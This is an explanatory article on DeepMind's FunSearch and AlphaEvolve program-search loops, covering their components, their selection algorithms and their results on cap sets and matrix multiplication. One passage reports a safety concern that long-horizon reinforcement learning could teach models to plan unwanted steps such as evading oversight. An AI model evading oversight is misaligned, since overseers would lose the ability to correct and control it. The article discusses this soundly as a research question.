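# FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and automated research without long-horizon agent training

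## What are these search loops, and what question do they raise?

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve are Google DeepMind systems that search for better computer programs by trial and error. A language model writes a small piece of code, a second program runs and scores it, and a fixed algorithm keeps the best results and prompts the model for more. No person has to judge the attempts during the search. Researchers have used such systems to find new objects in pure mathematics and to speed up the software and hardware that AI runs on.

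Google's scheduling program, Borg, assigns computing jobs to machines in the company's data centres. Several machines often have room for a new job, so Borg needs a rule for ranking them. A bad rule leaves some machines with idle processors but no free memory, which makes the idle processors unusable. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) started with the rule then in use. A language model proposed a change to it, and a simulator of the data centres scored the changed rule on past workloads. The search algorithm stored the rule with its score, picked a promising rule from all those stored so far, and sent it to the model for another change. The winning rule was a formula of a few lines, which Google deployed across all its machines. By the company's own measurement, it recovers 0.7% of computing capacity, which would otherwise go to waste. A rule like this is called a heuristic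 because it gives good answers quickly but doesn't guarantee the best ones.

### The parts of a search loop

A search loop is a fixed program that repeatedly prompts a language model for a candidate, scores it, stores it and chooses what to build on next. People write the search algorithm in advance, in ordinary code, and it follows the same instructions in every round.

A language model is a large neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next, one word or fragment of a word at a time. Its behaviour depends on its weights, often billions of numbers, which training adjusts until the predictions are good. Because the training text includes a lot of source code, the model can also write programs. A model is frozen if its weights do not change during the search, however it was trained beforehand. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from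 program search with large language models*, describe the model in FunSearch as frozen. They used Codey, a code-writing model that Google already offered to the public, and did not train it further on the problems they wanted to solve. A proposal is the output of one call to the model, either a new program or an edit to an existing one.

The evaluator is the code that runs a candidate program and returns one or more scores without human judgement. It can be very short. For example, if the aim is to find the largest network of points and lines with a certain property, the evaluator runs the program, checks that the resulting network has the property, and returns its size. The loop can't work without such a check, and Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out using AlphaEvolve for tasks that need manual experiments. People also choose what a candidate program has to produce. That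 choice and the scoring together are the formulation of the problem, which determines the space the loop can search.

Both systems search with an evolutionary algorithm, a method whose terms come from biology. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) introduces it through a simpler method, hill climbing. Suppose someone wants a network of 50 points with as many lines as possible, but with no triangle and no closed circuit of four lines. Hill climbing starts from a random network, adds or removes a line, keeps the change if the score goes up, and repeats until no small change helps. The network it stops at may still be far from the best.

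An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidates, so one dead end does not end the search. It makes altered copies of some candidates (mutation) and is more likely to build the next round from those with higher scores (selection). In a search loop, the candidates are programs, and the language model produces the mutations. The loop stores scored programs in the program database and draws on them for later prompts.

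### How long the search runs, and how long the trained behaviour is

Such searches can go on for a long time. The FunSearch results took on the order of a million proposals. AlphaEvolve makes do with thousands, and its improvements to the code that trains Google's Gemini models came out of days of automated experiments. Customers' accounts vary a good deal. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026), in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, quote the payments company Klarna, whose search went through nearly 6,000 candidate programs in three weeks, and the retailer Coolblue, which reports a better sales forecast after 200 iterations. (These are testimonials in a product announcement, so they are better evidence of how long people run the system than of how much they gain.)

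The length of a search is different from the length of the behaviour for which a model was rewarded in training. In reinforcement learning, a model acts, receives a reward, and has its weights changed to make the rewarded behaviour more likely. An episode is one attempt, from the first action to the last, over which the training procedure adds up the reward. An episode can be a single answer, such as a function that is rewarded according to whether it passes tests. It can also include hundreds of actions, with the model reading files, running experiments and rewriting code for hours before it receives any reward. Long-horizon training is reinforcement learning that rewards a model for the outcome of such a long chain of actions.

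A search can run for three weeks without any long-horizon training. In FunSearch, a typical prompt contains two earlier programs and the first line of a third, which the model completes. The search's progress is stored in the program database. Each call to the model starts afresh, and the model sees only the part of that progress included in its prompt.

The matrix multiplication work by Novikov and colleagues shows how much such short steps can change a program. AlphaEvolve developed a search algorithm there through 15 successive mutations of a starting program, changing the optimizer, the loss function and much else. No model call earned a reward for the final result. The important difference from reinforcement learning is that the scores determined which programs survived but did not change the model's weights.

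These search loops raise the question of whether automated research can run for days or weeks using a model that has only learned to do one short task well. Some safety researchers hope it can. They worry that rewarding a model for the outcome of a long chain of actions teaches it to plan across the whole chain, and that its plans could come to include steps its developers never wanted, such as evading oversight. A model rewarded only for single short answers has had less opportunity to learn this kind of planning, though whether that makes the whole system safer is a separate question.

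"Frozen" describes the model only during the search, so it does not settle the question. An operator could take a model that has already had plenty of long-horizon training, freeze it, and use it in a search loop. The evidence is clearer for FunSearch. Romera-Paredes and colleagues describe Codey as a model fine-tuned (trained further) on a large corpus of code, and they found that their results did not depend much on the exact choice of model. AlphaEvolve is harder to interpret because Novikov and colleagues observe that it performs better as the underlying model improves. If newer models owe part of their strength to long-horizon training, a loop that uses them benefits from that training even though it adds none of its own.

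The Decoder's *AlphaEvolve is Google DeepMind's new AI system that autonomously creates better algorithms* reports DeepMind's view that developers can also distil what AlphaEvolve achieves into the underlying language models, by training later versions to reproduce it. A model may therefore be frozen during each search but change between versions because of what the searches found.

### From genetic programming to a cloud service

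The idea of evolving computer programs is decades older than language models. In genetic programming, the field that developed it, researchers wrote the mutation rules by hand and chose which functions, variables and control structures the programs could contain. The rules then altered programs more or less at random. Random changes work poorly on code because one wrong symbol can stop a program from working at all, whereas a slight change to a neural network's weights usually changes its behaviour only slightly.

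*Evolution through Large Models* (Lehman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to mutate programs. The model had learned from programmers' edits on the code-sharing site GitHub, so it tended to suggest changes a person might make. In one test, the researchers planted up to five bugs in a short function that checks whether the sum of four bits is odd, and a single mutation had to fix them all. With five bugs, conventional random mutation failed in all 100,000 trials, while the language model, which had 300 million parameters (small even then), succeeded in some of its attempts. In the main experiment, the same approach started from a mediocre hand-made design and produced hundreds of thousands of working programs for simulated walking robots.

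Lehman and colleagues trained their model further on the successful changes it had made, so that it would get better at mutation as the search went on. Training a model during the search, on the problem it is solving, is now called test-time training. The choice between a frozen model and one that learns during the search has therefore existed since language models were first used for mutation.

FunSearch followed in December 2023. Romera-Paredes and colleagues credit Lehman's group with first showing that a language model and an automatic score can form a self-improving loop. Other groups had meanwhile used language models to evolve designs for neural networks. FunSearch ran on a larger scale, with many copies of the model and the evaluator working in parallel, and had a more ambitious target. In *FunSearch*, the announcement that accompanied the paper, Fawzi and Romera Paredes (2023) claim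 the first discovery made with a language model on a challenging open problem in science or mathematics. The problem concerned cap sets, which are collections of points in a high-dimensional grid with no three on a line. According to a later update to the announcement, the method no longer needed a model specialised in code and could run on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a general-purpose model.

FunSearch evolved a single Python function of 10 to 20 lines, and its evaluator had to finish within about 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve, which came out in May 2025, can rewrite whole files of several hundred lines in any programming language, and its evaluations can take hours on many machines at once. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) calls the system a coding agent, which can mislead because a fixed algorithm picks the programs the model builds on. A persistent agent, by contrast, is a model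 that works through many steps in one continuing session and decides for itself what to try next.

DeepMind did not release AlphaEvolve's code, but groups outside Google soon built their own versions. Georgiev and colleagues name three open ones: OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve. ShinkaEvolve comes from the company Sakana AI under a licence that permits free reuse. Its makers, Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025), mainly wanted efficiency. In *ShinkaEvolve*, they report beating AlphaEvolve with only 150 proposals on a standard test, which asks for 26 circles packed in a square with the largest possible sum of radii. Another open version, *CodeEvolve* (2025), beat both OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six of nine problems under matched budgets, but its own developers ran the comparison, so the ranking deserves some caution.

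Since 9 July 2026, anyone with a Google Cloud account has been able to rent AlphaEvolve. According to Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, a customer must supply a seed program, with the parts that can be changed marked, and an evaluator, which runs on machines the customer chooses. Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* says that the seed must already work, because the service does not turn a plain description into a first program. The same page lists FunSearch as "legacy".

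DeepMind has also tried a looser arrangement. Infobae's *Google usó agentes de IA para abaratar hasta 11,8 veces un cálculo* (2026) describes work from November 2026 in which teams of Gemini 4 agents looked for quantum algorithms that need fewer computing resources. An idea had to pass a formal proof check before it could enter a shared notebook, and every four hours agents from each team met in a virtual conference to compare proposals. This arrangement keeps the automatic check, but the agents also help decide which ideas deserve attention, a task that FunSearch and AlphaEvolve leave to a few lines of ordinary code.

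## How does the loop work, step by step?

FunSearch is the simpler of the two systems, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues published the code for its search algorithm and the settings they used. They ran it on the cap set problem, which is small enough in low dimensions to work through by hand.

### A cap set and the program that builds it

A cap set is a set of points with coordinates 0, 1 or 2 in which no three distinct points sum to zero modulo 3, meaning that no three have a sum divisible by 3 in every coordinate. Three coordinates have a sum divisible by 3 exactly when they are all equal or all different. The points 000, 011 and 022 can't all belong to the same cap set, because their first coordinates are all equal and their second and third coordinates are all different. Three such points form a line, so mathematicians also describe a cap set as having no three points on a line.

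The aim is to find the largest cap set in a given number of dimensions. In three dimensions there are 27 points, and the largest cap set contains 9 of them. Nobody knows the maximum beyond six dimensions. In eight dimensions there are 6,561 points, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues estimate that there are about 3¹⁶⁰⁰ possibilities, which is too many to try.

FunSearch searches for a program that chooses the points, rather than for the points themselves. A person writes most of that program beforehand, and this fixed part is called the skeleton. For cap sets, the skeleton is a greedy builder, meaning that it takes the best-looking option at every step and never undoes a choice. The language model can rewrite only the function `priority`, which assigns a number to each point. The builder starts with an empty set and keeps adding the point with the highest number, skipping any point that would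 complete a line with two points already in the set. When no more points fit, the evaluator returns the size of the set.

A program like this can be far shorter than the list it produces. For a related problem, FunSearch found a few lines of code that generate a set with more than 200,000 members.

The skeleton also limits what the loop can find, because the same builder has to produce every result. But it saves the model from rewriting the building and checking code in every proposal, where one mistake would ruin the program. `priority` scores each point independently of the points already chosen, which the builder uses only to check whether the next point is allowed. Romera-Paredes and colleagues were surprised that such simple programs did so well, and they got no better results when they made the function depend on the points already chosen.

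A new problem needs a new skeleton, but the rest of the loop stays the same. In bin packing, for example, the task is to fit items of various sizes into as few bins as possible. The evolved function rates the available bins for each arriving item, the skeleton puts the item into the highest-rated bin, and the score is minus the number of bins used.

The cap set search starts from a `priority` that returns 0 for every point. All points tie, so the builder takes them in dictionary order: 000, 001, 002, 010 and so on. It adds 000 and 001, then skips 002, which lies on a line with them. It adds 010 and 011, after which every other point beginning with 0 would complete a line. Among the points beginning with 1, it adds 100, 101, 110 and 111. It can't add any point beginning with 2, because each forms a line with one chosen point beginning with 0 and another beginning with 1. The builder ends with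 the eight points made only of 0s and 1s, so the starting program scores 8.

In n dimensions, the constant function gives 2ⁿ points by the same reasoning. *Extending Applications of FunSearch*, a project that reran the method with other language models, reports a starting size of 2,048 (2¹¹) in dimension 11. In dimension 8, the starting program gives 256 points, while the largest cap set known before FunSearch had 496.

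### From prompt to score

The first prompt can contain only the starting function, because the database holds nothing else yet. Suppose the model returns a function that gives priority 1 to every point whose third coordinate equals the sum of the squares of the other two, modulo 3, and priority 0 to the rest. Nine points meet the condition: 000, 011, 021, 101, 112, 122, 201, 212 and 222. No three of them form a line, so the builder takes all nine. Every remaining point would then complete a line, so the proposal scores 9, which is the maximum.

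The database can now supply the usual two earlier programs, and a prompt could look like this:

```python
"""Finds large cap sets."""

def priority_v0(el, n):
    return 0.0

def priority_v1(el, n):
    """Improved version of `priority_v0`."""
    return float((el[0]**2 + el[1]**2 - el[2]) % 3 == 0)

def priority_v2(el, n):
    """Improved version of `priority_v1`."""
```

FunSearch puts the lower-scoring program first in the prompt and numbers the functions in order, so the prompt reads like a series of improvements with the newest one missing. A model trained to continue text tends to write a function that fits the series. Prompts with two earlier programs worked better than prompts with one, since the model can combine features of both, and adding more programs brought diminishing returns.

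The prompt contains only the two functions and a few comments, without the greedy builder or the evaluator. Romera-Paredes and colleagues believe the model makes little use of context anyway, and they describe it as a source of varied, valid programs that occasionally contain an interesting idea. If they are right, scoring and selection must provide most of the search's direction.

FunSearch draws four completions from each prompt and sends each to an evaluator, which runs it in a sandbox. The sandbox blocks internet access, limits memory and stops the program after 30 seconds for cap sets or 300 seconds for bin packing. The evaluator rejects programs that crash, run out of time or produce an invalid set. It also rejects any function that calls one of the earlier versions from its prompt, so a new function can't just add a small correction to the output of `priority_v1`.

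Correct programs go into the database even if they score worse than those already there. Researchers often score a program on several inputs, such as different dimensions, and the list of scores is its signature. The database groups programs with the same signature into a cluster. For example, one function might build cap sets of 9 and 18 points in dimensions 3 and 4, while another builds sets of 8 and 19. Both average 13.5, but they go into different clusters because their different strengths suggest they work in different ways.

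### How FunSearch chooses what to build on

To fill a prompt, the database first picks clusters and then one program from each. If cluster i has score sᵢ (usually the average over the inputs), the probability of picking it is

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / T)

Here exp is the exponential function, and the sum runs over all the candidate clusters. T is the temperature, which sets how strongly the choice favours high scores. The database almost always picks the highest-scoring cluster when T is close to zero, and gives all clusters nearly equal chances when T is very high.

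In the example, the two clusters have scores of 9 and 8. At T = 1, the cluster with score 9 is drawn with probability e⁹ / (e⁹ + e⁸), or 0.73, so the weaker program is still drawn about a quarter of the time. Only the difference between the scores matters, so clusters with scores of 109 and 108 would have the same probabilities.

The temperature changes during the search according to a second formula:

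T = T₀ · (1 − (n mod N) / N)

Here n is the number of programs stored in the population so far, T₀ is the starting temperature, and N is the length of a cycle. The temperature falls linearly from T₀ almost to zero over N programs, then jumps back to T₀. As it falls, the choice favors high-scoring clusters more strongly, and the jump gives weaker clusters another chance.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues set T₀ to 0.1 and N to 30,000, which favors higher scores much more strongly than in the example. At T = 0.1, a score of 9 beats a score of 8 by about 22,000 to 1. The probability of picking the higher-scoring cluster falls back to 0.73 only when the average scores differ by a tenth of a point. When scores differ by whole points, the formula nearly always picks the top cluster, so FunSearch has to get most of its variety from elsewhere.

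Within a cluster, the database favours shorter programs. (The formula printed for this step seems to contain a sign error. It divides by a negative number and, taken literally, would favour longer programs, which contradicts the text around it.)

### Islands and resets

Much of the variety comes from islands, which are separate populations of programs that evolve side by side. FunSearch has ten, and each begins with a copy of the same starting program. For every prompt, the database picks an island with equal probability and takes both earlier programs from it. The new programs go back to the same island. Each island has its own set of the clusters and temperatures described above.

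FunSearch evolves ten separate populations, called islands, because a single population can fill up with programs that no small change will improve. With ten, some may get stuck while others keep improving. But if the islands stayed completely separate, a good idea on one would never reach the rest, so FunSearch resets the weaker half every four hours. It ranks the islands by their best program alone, deletes everything on the bottom five, and restarts each of those with a copy of the best program from a randomly chosen surviving island.

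Suppose that at the reset, three of the ten islands have the 9-point program and the other seven still have only 8-point programs. The three survive, along with two of the seven, chosen by a tiny random tie-breaker. Each of the five emptied islands then has a three-in-five chance of receiving a program that scores 9. On average, six islands have such a program after the reset, and the search can still follow other routes on the remaining four.

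The steps run asynchronously. In the standard setup, 15 copies of the model write programs while 140 evaluators run them, and all of them exchange results with one database. For a problem related to cap sets, Romera-Paredes and colleagues estimate that two million proposals take two days and cost $800 to $1,400 on rented machines. Two days allow for twelve resets. At that rate, an island receives at most about 17,000 programs between resets, so an island that is reset every time never completes a full temperature cycle.

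### AlphaEvolve's six steps

AlphaEvolve has the same basic loop, with larger programs and longer prompts. Novikov and colleagues write its controller, the code that coordinates everything else, in six lines:

1. The database supplies a parent program to change and some other programs as inspiration.
2. The prompt sampler, a piece of ordinary code, turns them into a prompt.
3. The language model writes an edit.
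4. The controller applies the edit to the parent, which produces a child program.
5. The evaluator runs the child and scores it.
6. The database stores the child with its results.

The user puts special comments at the start and end of each block of code that the loop may change. Everything outside these blocks is the skeleton. The starting code has to be complete, but it can be as crude as a function that always returns the same number.

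The model usually writes its edit in a SEARCH/REPLACE format. It copies the exact lines to be replaced, then gives the new lines, and the controller makes the substitution. One response can contain several such edits, so the model can change distant parts of a long file without reproducing the rest. For short programs, users can have the model rewrite the whole block instead.

Novikov and colleagues illustrate this with a program that trains a neural network to recognise images. The prompt shows an earlier version that classified 79.6% of the images correctly, followed by the current version, at 86.2%. The model's output starts with an argument that the network is too small and needs some protection against overfitting (learning the training images too closely). Its edits then add layers and switch to a training method that keeps the weights small. The evaluator would have to train the changed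 network to test this argument. The scoring function is outside the marked blocks, so the loop does not evolve it.

Khrulkov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) built *GigaEvo*, an open system modelled on AlphaEvolve. They found that many freely available models struggle to produce edits in a valid format, so they mostly had the model write complete programs and told it to keep its changes local.

### Richer prompts from more than one model

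AlphaEvolve used Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Pro together. Flash generates proposals faster. Pro is stronger and occasionally supplies a better idea, which the search can then develop through many attempts that take less compute. FunSearch used only a fast model, because its designers valued the number of proposals over their quality.

AlphaEvolve's prompts also contain much more information than FunSearch's. They can include instructions, equations and research papers, along with the scores and outputs of earlier programs. The user can write alternative wordings for parts of the prompt, and the sampler picks one at random to make the answers more varied.

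AlphaEvolve can also evolve some of its instructions. In an extra step, the language model suggests instructions and background for later prompts, which AlphaEvolve stores in a separate database and evolves alongside the programs. This lets the model influence how later calls approach the problem, but ordinary code still decides when to use its suggestions.

Before a run begins, the user describes the goal in ordinary language and typically supplies a naive first program, according to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve. The experts in the study discovered many of the problem's real constraints only once experiments were running. They spent many months uncovering these constraints and finding scores that would steer the search towards valid solutions. The automatic loop runs only between one revision of the constraints or scores and the next.

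### Staged evaluation and several scores

Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to use around 100 hours of computing to evaluate a single candidate. To avoid wasting that time on a program with an obvious flaw, AlphaEvolve can evaluate programs in stages. It first runs a new program on a small scale to expose outright faults. It then runs the program on increasingly difficult test cases, moving to the next stage only if the program did well enough in all the earlier ones.

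Running a quick test first can save a lot of time. Suppose that a full test takes ten hours, a quick test takes one minute, and one proposal in twenty passes the quick test. Testing 1,000 proposals in full would take 10,000 hours, but running the quick test first would reduce that to about 517 hours. However, the quick test might reject a program that would have done well on the hard cases, so choosing its difficulty and pass mark becomes part of formulating the problem.

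Slow evaluation also limits how many generations the search can run, because a program can't become a parent until it has been scored. If each evaluation takes ten hours, a line of descent gets through about 16 generations in a week, hardly more than the 15 mutations that produced AlphaEvolve's matrix multiplication algorithm. AlphaEvolve therefore splits long evaluations across many machines where it can. Evaluating more candidates at the same time would only add lines of descent, without making any of them longer.

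An evaluator can also return several scores. In the matrix multiplication work, each candidate was a search algorithm, which the evaluator ran many times from random starting points. One score was the smallest number of multiplications that any run reached, and another was the share of runs that reached it. Two candidates that reached the same number could still differ in how reliably they did so, and the loop could build on the more reliable one even before either set a new record.

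Novikov and colleagues found that scoring programs on extra measures often helps even when the user cares about only one. They suggest this may be because programs that do well by different measures tend to be built differently, so showing them to the model leads to more varied proposals.

Some qualities, such as a program's simplicity, are hard to measure with code. AlphaEvolve can have a language model grade them, then use the grade as another score or as a reason to discard the program. No person has to judge the result, but the model's grade is a weaker check than counting the points in a cap set.

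### MAP-Elites: a best program for every kind

The database has to keep improving the best programs without losing unusual ones that might lead to better programs later. Novikov and colleagues describe AlphaEvolve's solution in one sentence, as an algorithm inspired by a combination of islands and MAP-Elites.

*Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015) introduced MAP-Elites, an algorithm that searches for the best solution of each kind rather than a single overall winner. The user first chooses features that describe a candidate without ranking it, such as a walking robot's height and weight. The algorithm divides the range of these features into cells, usually with a regular grid, and keeps the best candidate found so far in each cell, called its elite (Mouret, 2018, *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*). A new candidate competes only with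 the elite in its own cell and replaces it if it scores higher. If the cell is empty, the candidate fills it.

For programs, one feature could be length. Suppose the cap set search has one cell for functions of up to five lines and another for longer ones. The constant function, which scores 8, is one line long, so it goes in the short cell. A 20-line function that scores 9 goes in the other, and the database keeps both even though the constant function scores lower. If the model then proposes the one-line function with the squares, which also scores 9, it replaces the constant function, and the 20-line function stays. The database now holds two different functions that score 9, which later prompts can combine.

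FunSearch keeps every correct program on an island until a reset deletes them all, and relies on its selection formula to avoid picking the weak ones. MAP-Elites removes a program as soon as a better one of the same kind arrives, so a weak program can stay indefinitely if none does.

Mouret also points out that MAP-Elites needs a great many evaluations to fill its cells with good candidates. This is awkward for AlphaEvolve, whose evaluations can be very expensive, and may be one reason why it uses an algorithm "inspired by" MAP-Elites and not the standard version. (The white paper gives no reason.)

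Later accounts add some details, but they don't always agree. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the system to code for computing on encrypted data, lists program length and code complexity as typical features. In its description, only correct programs near the top of the ranking return to the database, whereas the six lines in the white paper add every child.

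Khrulkov and colleagues complain that the published description leaves many choices open, so they had to make their own. Their standard grid has two features, the program's score and whether it runs correctly. Programs therefore compete only with others in the same band of scores, which preserves programs of varying quality rather than a range of different designs. Their system also allows several islands, each with its own features, which occasionally exchange their best programs. They came close to AlphaEvolve's published result on one geometry problem and slightly exceeded it on another, so a loop of this type can evidently work without DeepMind's exact database.

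### Fewer proposals, each with more behind it

AlphaEvolve needs far fewer proposals than FunSearch, but it doesn't necessarily use less computing time. In the two-day FunSearch run described above, 160 evaluators had 7,680 hours of processor time for two million programs, or about 14 seconds each. At 100 hours per candidate, the same time would cover only about 77 AlphaEvolve evaluations. The hours aren't strictly comparable, because AlphaEvolve can also use specialised AI chips. Still, AlphaEvolve puts far more computation into each proposal than FunSearch, which makes a huge number of quick guesses about one short function. AlphaEvolve uses a stronger model, gives it more information in each prompt and tests each candidate much more thoroughly.

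This also changes which problems suit each system. A 20-line function that runs in seconds is a good target for FunSearch. Code that has to train a neural network before it can be evaluated would be impractical to test a million times, so it needs AlphaEvolve's smaller number of proposals.

A FunSearch program builds a mathematical object from scratch each time it runs. For many problems, Novikov and colleagues instead used AlphaEvolve to evolve programs that search for the object. Each program had a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best object that earlier programs had found. The programs that did best early in a run made large improvements to a poor object, while those that did best later made fine adjustments. The final object therefore often came from several programs in succession, none of which could have produced it alone.

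Novikov and colleagues suspect that this works better for objects with little symmetry, and that programs that build an object from scratch work better for highly symmetric ones, because a short program can describe them.

### Where the loop keeps its memory

FunSearch stores all of its search progress as text and numbers, so an operator could stop it halfway, switch to another language model and continue from the same database. Khrulkov and colleagues built an option like this into GigaEvo, where a new run can start from the programs left by an earlier one.

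A FunSearch call can influence a later one only if its proposal runs correctly, the selection rule picks it, and its code then appears in a prompt. Later prompts contain no record of proposals that crash, so the model may repeat the same mistake thousands of times. This repetition is acceptable because each proposal takes little compute.

AlphaEvolve stores more, including the programs' outputs and the instructions the model suggested for later prompts. In GigaEvo, a language model also compares each program with its parent after evaluation and writes notes on what helped or harmed it, using the error message if the program crashed. For one geometry problem, the model noted that the code set no minimum distance between points. Later prompts include a selection of these notes, so the system can learn from a mistake without changing the model's weights. However, the notes are partly the model's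 own interpretation of what happened, and no evaluator checks whether that interpretation is correct.

The table lists the parts of both systems, what each part keeps between model calls, and whether it was trained.

| Component | What it keeps between calls | Trained? |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Nothing new; its weights stay fixed | Yes, before the search but not during it |
| Prompt builder | Only its fixed template and settings | No |
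| Evaluator | Only its fixed tests and scoring code | No, unless a language model grades some qualities; that model had its training beforehand |
| Program database | Programs and their scores, sorted by island and by cluster or cell | No |
| Selection and reset rules (FunSearch) | The number of programs on each island, each island's best program and score, and the time of the last reset | No |
| Instruction database (AlphaEvolve) | Instructions and background for later prompts | No, but a trained model writes the contents |
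| Best object so far (some AlphaEvolve runs) | The mathematical object that the next program has to improve | No |
| Controller | Jobs still in progress | No |

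## What have the loops found in mathematics?

Nearly all the mathematical discoveries of FunSearch and AlphaEvolve are explicit objects, such as a set of points, a packing of circles or a recipe for multiplying matrices. Such an object proves a bound. For example, a cap set with 512 points in eight dimensions proves that the largest one has at least 512, which anyone can confirm by checking that no three of the points lie on a line. It doesn't prove that a cap set of 513 is impossible, which would take an argument covering every possible set.

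Mathematicians call a statement like "at least 512" a lower bound and an "at most" statement an upper bound. An explicit object gives a lower bound when the aim is to make something as large as possible, and an upper bound when the aim is to make it as small as possible. The gap between the two bounds shows how much of the problem remains open.

### Larger cap sets

In dimensions 3 to 7, FunSearch matched the largest known cap sets, which have 9, 20, 45, 112 and 236 points. In dimension 8 it found one with 512 points, where the previous best had 496. Only 4 of the 140 runs by Romera-Paredes and colleagues found a set that large.

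The evolved program also showed some of the set's structure. Its `priority` function checks whether a point has the same value in mirrored positions, such as the second coordinate and the last. From this, the researchers worked out by hand that the set consists of four groups of 128 points, each defined by a short rule about which coordinates are zero and how many mirrored pairs match. They noticed that the set strongly resembles the Hill cap, the optimal set of 112 points in six dimensions.

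FunSearch's other cap set result concerns how fast the largest cap set grows with the dimension. Appending the coordinates of every point in one cap set to those of every point in another gives a cap set whose dimension is the sum of the two dimensions. Combining the 9-point set in three dimensions with itself gives 81 points in six dimensions, where the largest cap set has 112. If cₙ is the size of the largest cap set in n dimensions, the capacity C is the smallest number that cₙ^(1/n) never exceeds, and cₙ grows roughly like Cⁿ.

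The 512-point set in dimension 8 gives a lower bound of 512^(1/8), or about 2.181, on the growth rate C. This is weaker than the bound of 2.2180 that mathematicians already had. Romera-Paredes and colleagues improved on that bound with admissible sets, which specify how to combine small cap sets into very large ones.

An admissible set contains strings of n digits, each 0, 1 or 2. Every string has exactly w non-zero digits, and no two strings have them in the same positions. Any three strings must have a position where their digits are 0, 1 and 2 in some order, or two 0s and a 1, or two 0s and a 2. For n = 12 and w = 7, there are 792 ways to choose the non-zero positions, so a full-size set has 792 strings. Finding such a set, which FunSearch did in 60% of its runs, raised the lower bound on C to 2.2184.

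The researchers then read the program and saw that it treated the 12 positions as four groups of three. Rotating the positions within any group left the set unchanged. They restricted the search to sets with this symmetry, which made the search space much smaller and let them handle longer strings. A full-size set for n = 15 and w = 10 gave 2.2194. A partial set for n = 24 and w = 17, with 237,984 of the 346,104 possible strings, gave 2.2202.

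Romera-Paredes and colleagues describe this as the largest improvement to the lower bound in 20 years, but it is still small. Going from 2.2180 to 2.2202 makes the guaranteed cap set only about 2.7 times as large in 1,000 dimensions, and the best upper bound on C is much higher, at 2.756. Much of the gain came from a person who spotted a symmetry and changed the formulation, after which the loop searched again.

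### Multiplying 4 by 4 matrices with 48 multiplications

The textbook method for multiplying two 2 by 2 matrices takes eight multiplications of numbers. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a method that takes seven but uses more additions. His method also works when the entries are themselves matrices. A 4 by 4 matrix can be treated as a 2 by 2 arrangement of smaller blocks, so multiplying two of them takes seven block multiplications, each of which takes seven multiplications of numbers. The total is 49, compared with 64 for the textbook method. For large matrices, one can keep splitting the blocks in this way, and the saving grows because multiplying two blocks takes far more work than adding them.

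One of Strassen's seven products is (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂), where the a's are entries of the first matrix and the b's are entries of the second. Each of the other six is also a weighted sum of a's times a weighted sum of b's. Each entry of the answer is a weighted sum of the seven products.

Finding such a method amounts to filling in a three-dimensional table T. The cell T[i, j, k] holds 1 if the i-th entry of the first matrix times the j-th entry of the second belongs in the k-th entry of the answer, and 0 if it doesn't. Each product r has three lists of weights: uᵣ for the first matrix, vᵣ for the second, and wᵣ for how much of the product goes into each entry of the answer. A method with R multiplications is correct if, for every cell,

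T[i, j, k] = u₁[i]·v₁[j]·w₁[k] + u₂[i]·v₂[j]·w₂[k] + … + u_R[i]·v_R[j]·w_R[k]

Mathematicians call the table a tensor and the sum a decomposition. A decomposition with fewer terms gives a method with fewer multiplications. For 4 by 4 matrices, the table has 4,096 cells, 64 of which hold a 1. A method with 48 multiplications has 2,304 weights, which together must reproduce every cell exactly.

The weights came from the search program that AlphaEvolve evolved, not directly from the language model. Novikov and colleagues started with a standard numerical method, which picks random weights, measures how far the sum is from T, and repeatedly adjusts the weights to shrink the error. The evolved version adds random noise to help the search avoid getting stuck. It also penalises weights that are far from any integer or half-integer, increasingly so as the search goes on.

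That penalty matters because an approximate decomposition would give only approximate matrix products. The evaluator therefore rounded every weight to the nearest integer or half-integer before scoring, so the final method is exact.

The evolved program found a decomposition with 48 terms whose weights are complex numbers (numbers that can include the square root of −1). It also multiplies real matrices correctly, but the intermediate steps use complex arithmetic. When it is applied repeatedly to blocks of larger matrices, the number of multiplications needed for two n by n matrices grows like n^2.79, compared with n^2.81 for Strassen's method.

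AlphaEvolve found the first decomposition of T with 48 terms over the complex numbers, 56 years after Strassen published his method, which uses 49 multiplications and works in any number system. In 2022, a system that Fawzi and colleagues at DeepMind trained by reinforcement learning found a method with 47, but it works only in arithmetic with the numbers 0 and 1, where 1 + 1 = 0. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that methods with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed for ordinary numbers, but those methods don't correspond to decompositions of T and can't be applied repeatedly to blocks.

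Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 54 matrix sizes. It improved the best known number of multiplications for 14 of them, equalled it for 38 and fell short for two. The largest reductions were of three multiplications, from 66 to 63 for a 3 by 4 matrix times a 4 by 7 matrix, and from 93 to 90 for a 4 by 5 matrix times a 5 by 6 matrix. Another group also reached 90 at about the same time. For two 3 by 3 matrices, AlphaEvolve only equalled the known 23, and for two 6 by 6 matrices it needed 156, compared with the 153 others had achieved. The evolved programs often ran out of memory beyond 5 by 5, so the method doesn't extend easily to larger sizes.

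The 48-term result came from a simple starting program. For some other sizes, the researchers got better results by putting their own ideas into the starting code.

### Fifty open problems, with large and small gains

Novikov and colleagues also ran AlphaEvolve on more than 50 problems in analysis, combinatorics, number theory and geometry. It matched the best known object in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. These percentages are for a chosen set of problems. Two outside mathematicians, Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao, suggested most of the problems that led to discoveries and advised on how to formulate them for the system.

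An "improvement" can be anything from a visible change to a difference in the sixth decimal place.

| Problem | Best before | AlphaEvolve | Known limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős's minimum overlap problem (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | at least 0.379005 |
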